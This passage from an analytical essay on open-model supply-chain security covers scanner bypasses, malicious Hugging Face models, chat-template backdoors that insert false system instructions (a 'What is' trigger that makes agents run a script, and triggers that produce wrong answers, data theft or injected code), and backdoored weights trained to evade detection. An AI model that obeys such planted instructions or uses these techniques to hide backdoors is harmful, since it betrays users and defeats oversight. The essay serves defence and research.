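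The defaults in current versions of the two libraries had thus closed two of the three routes without any effort from users. The third still depended on whether the user enabled the setting, and the fake Qwen2 models relied on users doing so. That decision is hard to make well because some legitimate models will not load without the setting, and reading their code first takes time and some skill in Python.

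Defaults also protect only people who update their software. Hugging Face fixed the Transformers flaw within ten days of Pluto Security's report and released the Diffusers fix six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported theirs, which are both respectable times. But the release notes for the Transformers fix listed "a security vulnerability" among routine repairs, and the public entry describing the danger appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of installations, or 7 to 8 million downloads a week. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems set to a fixed version, and most of the installations would have lacked the `kernels` add-on. Even so, their owners had little way of knowing that they needed to act.

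The objection that the argument leaves the work to users is therefore partly out of date. Hugging Face and PyTorch have taken over much of that work, and Hugging Face has complained that other large companies left it to pay for the safeguards around pickle. The Transformers fix moved a little more of the work away from users. Unless the user has enabled `trust_remote_code`, the library now accepts attention code only from one official Hugging Face account, which amounts to an automatic provenance check.

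Neither PyTorch nor Transformers sandboxes a downloaded model by default, so each user or company has to build a sandbox, keep valuable credentials out of it and restrict its network access. Hugging Face has a security team and strong reasons to sandbox well, yet an intruder crossed from one of its processing workers into its internal clusters. A student with a laptop or a small company with one rented server is unlikely to do better. Sandboxing covers the failures of safe formats and provenance checks, but for these users it also takes the most work of the three.

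## What dedicated model-security tools add

HiddenLayer, which sells model-security tools, writes that "models are code," much as PyTorch's policy calls them programs. PyTorch's maintainers conclude that people should treat an untrusted model like any other untrusted program, mostly by isolating it. HiddenLayer calls sandboxing "a great first step" but wants people to scan every model for malicious content before doing anything else with it.

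The vendors base their case largely on how people work. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that data scientists often put speed ahead of security, so many companies still use pickle and need protection from it. ReversingLabs adds that the usual advice, to open pickle files only from trusted sources, does not suit a site where strangers share their work. Protect AI argues more broadly that companies now rely on models for important operations and must check them to prevent breaches, data leaks and bad decisions.

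All four companies sell security products. JFrog recommends two of its own products in its article, and ReversingLabs ends by inviting readers who still need pickle to contact the company. But outsiders can check much of what the companies report, and Hugging Face and the developers of free tools have fixed problems that the companies found. JFrog also recommends ordinary controls such as safetensors and sandboxes. The vendors' only objection to these controls is that they are not enough.

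### Picklescan and its blocklist

Hugging Face checks uploaded pickle files with Picklescan, a free tool by an independent developer. Hugging Face had built a similar tool but decided to contribute to Picklescan instead. The scanner lists a file's instructions without running them, picks out the functions the file would import, and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. This works against simple attacks. When the security company Checkmarx uploaded plain malicious test models, Hugging Face flagged them.

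A blocklist like this can never be complete, because any Python library might contain a function that could be used to run code. ReversingLabs notes that Checkmarx later found such functions missing from the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a malicious test file, uploaded to Hugging Face, that no scanner there recognized. Picklescan also has to read each file exactly as PyTorch will. If they differ, an attacker can write a file that PyTorch loads but Picklescan cannot read correctly.

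In early 2025 ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained code to give an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face had not flagged either. The uploader had compressed them in an unusual way, which probably kept Picklescan from reading them. The compression also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a working attack. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of hearing about them.

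The pickle data in both models was also damaged partway through, and ReversingLabs built a harmless damaged file to test the effect. Picklescan reported an error when it reached the damage and gave no warning about the dangerous function earlier in the file. Python's loader also stopped there, but it runs instructions as it reads them, so it had already run the code. Hugging Face changed Picklescan to handle damaged files.

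JFrog found three more ways to get past Picklescan and reported them in June 2025. Picklescan relied on a file's extension to identify its type, while PyTorch checked the contents. Picklescan also stopped scanning an archive if a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch loaded it anyway. Finally, Picklescan matched the names of blocked libraries too strictly, so it labeled some dangerous imports only "suspicious." JFrog scored each flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which seems high for the last one, since users would still have seen a warning. The developer fixed all three by 2 September.

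Picklescan returned an error rather than a clean result for the misleading extension, the wrong checksum and the damaged file. A company that refused every file it could not scan would have blocked all three. JFrog recommends this rule, which companies can follow without buying a better scanner.

### Better scanners or no pickle

Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, lets a pickle file import only functions on an approved list. To build the list, the firm examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them used the same few imports. In the firm's test, Fickling caught all of the malicious files and accepted 99% of the safe ones. Trail of Bits had made the malicious files itself by adding attack code to clean ones, so the test is weak evidence of how Fickling would do against an attacker who studies the approved list for mistakes. But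 that attacker would have only a short list to work with, whereas someone trying to get past Picklescan can search every Python library for a function it doesn't block.

JFrog argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch security off, and that a blocklist strikes the right balance if a dedicated research team maintains it. JFrog sells the work of such a team. Given the 99% figure, much of this objection doesn't apply to popular models, though unusual ones would presumably set off more false alarms. PyTorch's `weights_only` option also approves only a limited set of functions, so anyone who uses PyTorch's current defaults already has an allowlist.

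These failures are a better argument for giving up pickle than for buying a better scanner, and the companies that found them mostly agree. JFrog tells organizations to use only safe formats such as safetensors. Trail of Bits advises readers to avoid pickle entirely in its announcement of Fickling. ReversingLabs expects people to find more ways around the scanners. A pickle scanner is still useful to a laboratory with years of old files, or to someone who needs a model that nobody has converted, but fewer people should need one each year.

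### Scanning on the hub itself

Hugging Face users already get some commercial scanning for free. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs a malware scanner over every file in a repository each time the repository changes. The site also shows the results of scans by JFrog and Protect AI. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* dates its partnership with the site to October 2024 and announces four new types of check. The number in the title is how many models were scanned, not how many were dangerous.

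JFrog's scanner tries to work out what any code in a model file would do, because such code is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. JFrog complained that the scanners already on the site produced many false alarms. Examining what the code would do is an advantage over checking it against a list of names, since people who see many false alarms tend to stop reading them.

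The scanning has gaps. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with nine billion weights takes about 4.5 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight. Pickle scanners also have nothing to inspect in a repository without pickle files. ThreatRoundup reports that the account behind the fake Llama model of November 2026 uploaded such a repository, and that the site showed no warning about it.

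JFrog's researchers found that account anyway. Vendors have discovered many of the publicly known malicious models, which Hugging Face can then remove for everyone. Customers pay for this research, but people who never buy a scanner also benefit from it.

### How common malicious models are

The known number of malicious models is small. In the article that NTIA cited in 2024, JFrog reported roughly 100 models that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog called ten "truly malicious," according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, an Ars Technica report from March 2024. HiddenLayer estimated that Hugging Face had more than 500,000 models around that time. If JFrog had examined all of them, ten would be a rate of under 20 per million.

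The November 2026 scan by Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models among 3,273,389 repositories, or one in about 655,000. Most repositories contain no GGUF file, so a fairer rate counts only those that do. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives their number as 226,310, which makes the rate one in about 45,000. All five models were advertised as versions with the safeguards removed, so someone searching for such models ran a higher risk than someone who downloaded Qwen from its developer.

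These rates are minimums. Düzgün counted only models that were online on the day of the scan, and Hugging Face had disabled the fake Llama account's 13 repositories two days earlier. The software read 572,184 chat templates without running them and looked for data hidden after the weights. The count therefore leaves out malicious pickle and Python files as well as backdoored weights, and a well-disguised template could have been missed. Copies can also stay online after a model is removed. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but KIberblick found the file from one of them still on Ollama, another site for local models, with 173 downloads.

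The headline of Düzgün's article refers to "2400+ Victims," but the figure comes from 2,428 downloads, and the article itself explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that loading one of the files did nothing harmful by itself. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an attacker control a computer.) Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a model look popular. Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer suspected this had happened with the fake OpenAI repository, whose count had reached 244,000.

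An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the five models, which together had 1,946 of the downloads. Both contained the Windows trojan, but their chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November, days after uploading them, the account changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied that command into Windows would unpack and start the trojan. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the trojan but not the command to run it.

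The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents, programs in which a model can take actions such as running commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is," the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of these files. This supports the vendors' claim that general security software is not enough. But the program that does detect them, Düzgün's gguf-radar, is free. KIberblick had not tested it and advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation, as people are also advised to do with models.

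### Poisoned chat templates

The Mir2k and timdedid attacks are a problem for the hygiene argument's first premise, that a malicious model does its harm by running code. A chat template is a small program, but these templates did nothing to the computer directly. They added text to the conversation and could do harm only through the model's response and what a user or an agent then did with it. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that adds an instruction to a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message.

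Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well backdoors in chat templates work in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They altered the templates of 18 models from seven families and left the weights alone. In one experiment, the altered template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the phrase "please answer precisely" appeared. They asked each model 500 factual questions with and without the phrase, using both the original and the altered template. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template and barely changed when only the phrase or only the altered template was present, but it fell to 15% when both were. One model wrote fluently that Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had actually wanted him to become a priest.

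In another experiment, the template instructed the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. No model did so without the trigger. With the trigger, an average of 90% of answers contained the link when it was meant to be visible, and 81% when the instruction was to hide it. Results were similar in all four programs tested for running models, which is unsurprising, since each applies the template before passing any text to the model.

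Larger models tended to follow the hidden instruction more reliably. The smallest Llama model still answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit, though they say they have not shown cause and effect.

Results varied more with agents. On a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's instruction in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, and a third did so in 19%. The third model often reached its output limit while still reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task. Defenses against prompt injection mostly failed because they filter text from users and web pages, while the template puts the attacker's instruction in the system prompt, which they don't check. One defense cut the attack's success rate on a second set of tasks from 83% to 36%, but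 it left the agent unable to complete any legitimate work.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned models. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. Both answers follow the rule in PyTorch's policy. They are harder to defend here, because a template inside a GGUF file is less visible than a Python file and few users know it exists.

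Poisoned templates are nonetheless fairly easy to catch. The template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a small program that does this provenance check, but they doubt it would work on a large scale, because many organizations change templates for good reasons and each change would set off an alarm. They also warn that attackers could disguise a template to get past software that looks for typical signs of an attack.

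In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Hugging Face could review that many by hand, approve the harmless ones and put a warning on any template it had not seen before. This is Fickling's method applied to templates, and it would have marked the Mir2k files on the day their templates changed. It would be a dedicated model-security tool, but a simple one that the hub could run for everybody.

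### Backdoored weights

A person can review a template in minutes but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. Safe formats and pickle scanners don't protect against backdoored weights, which are the danger that the footnote in PyTorch's policy addresses. Vendors would have a strong case for dedicated tools if they could detect such weights reliably, but the evidence so far is mixed and comes mostly from small models.

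*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the original and measures how strongly the changes respond to each word or piece of a word. It then compares those scores with scores from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original. In one example, a model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates.

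The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then played an attacker who knew the method and trained models to keep the measured signal low. The method found the trigger in none of these eight models, though their backdoors still worked every time and their accuracy on normal prompts did not change. The method might catch criminals who have never heard of it, but once a hub used it openly, attackers could adapt with little effort.

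Khilar's survey of other work reports similar results. Among methods that run the model, the best detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Methods that only read weights get worse as models grow. One separated poisoned from clean add-on weights perfectly for models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures." Cryptographers have also proved that for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Those proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, so a backdoor trained into a model may be easier to find.

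Dedicated tools can also raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner that combines several methods and reports its results on 22 models used during its development. The scanner correctly labeled four of the five backdoored models, but it labeled the fifth "suspicious," along with all 17 clean ones. A tool like this can help an investigator decide which models to examine first, but a company could not use it to approve models, because it did not clear any of the clean ones.

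Dedicated tools are therefore least reliable against backdoored weights, the threat that ordinary controls also handle worst. No vendor can yet guarantee that a large model's weights are free of backdoors, and the counts of malicious models don't measure how many backdoored ones are on the hubs.

### Limiting what a model may do

Supporters of the hygiene argument can reply that users do not need to detect a bad model if the model cannot do much damage. KIberblick notes that the timdedid attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. ThreatRoundup advises people to keep such agents off any machine with their real accounts and to use a disposable virtual machine. Companies need limits like these even for models they trust, since a non-malicious model can still make a mistake or follow an instruction hidden in a web page. Guarding against a malicious model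 may then take little extra work.

The reply is weaker where the harmful act looks like part of the job. Fogel and colleagues gave a poisoned model to an agent that shops online. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details (invented for the test) to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. The agent needed the card number to make the purchase. A rule that let it contact only the shop's website might have stopped the theft, but someone would have had to write it in advance.

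They also tested a coding agent, using a template triggered by the phrase "make it production ready." The agent improved the application as asked but also added a line that loaded the attacker's script in the browser of anyone who visited the finished site. A sandbox would not have helped once the developer published the code. Someone reviewing the changes could have spotted the line, just as they could if a human contractor had added it. A person who asks a poisoned model a factual question has fewer protections, because restricting the model's permissions does not prevent a wrong answer and the person can only check it elsewhere.
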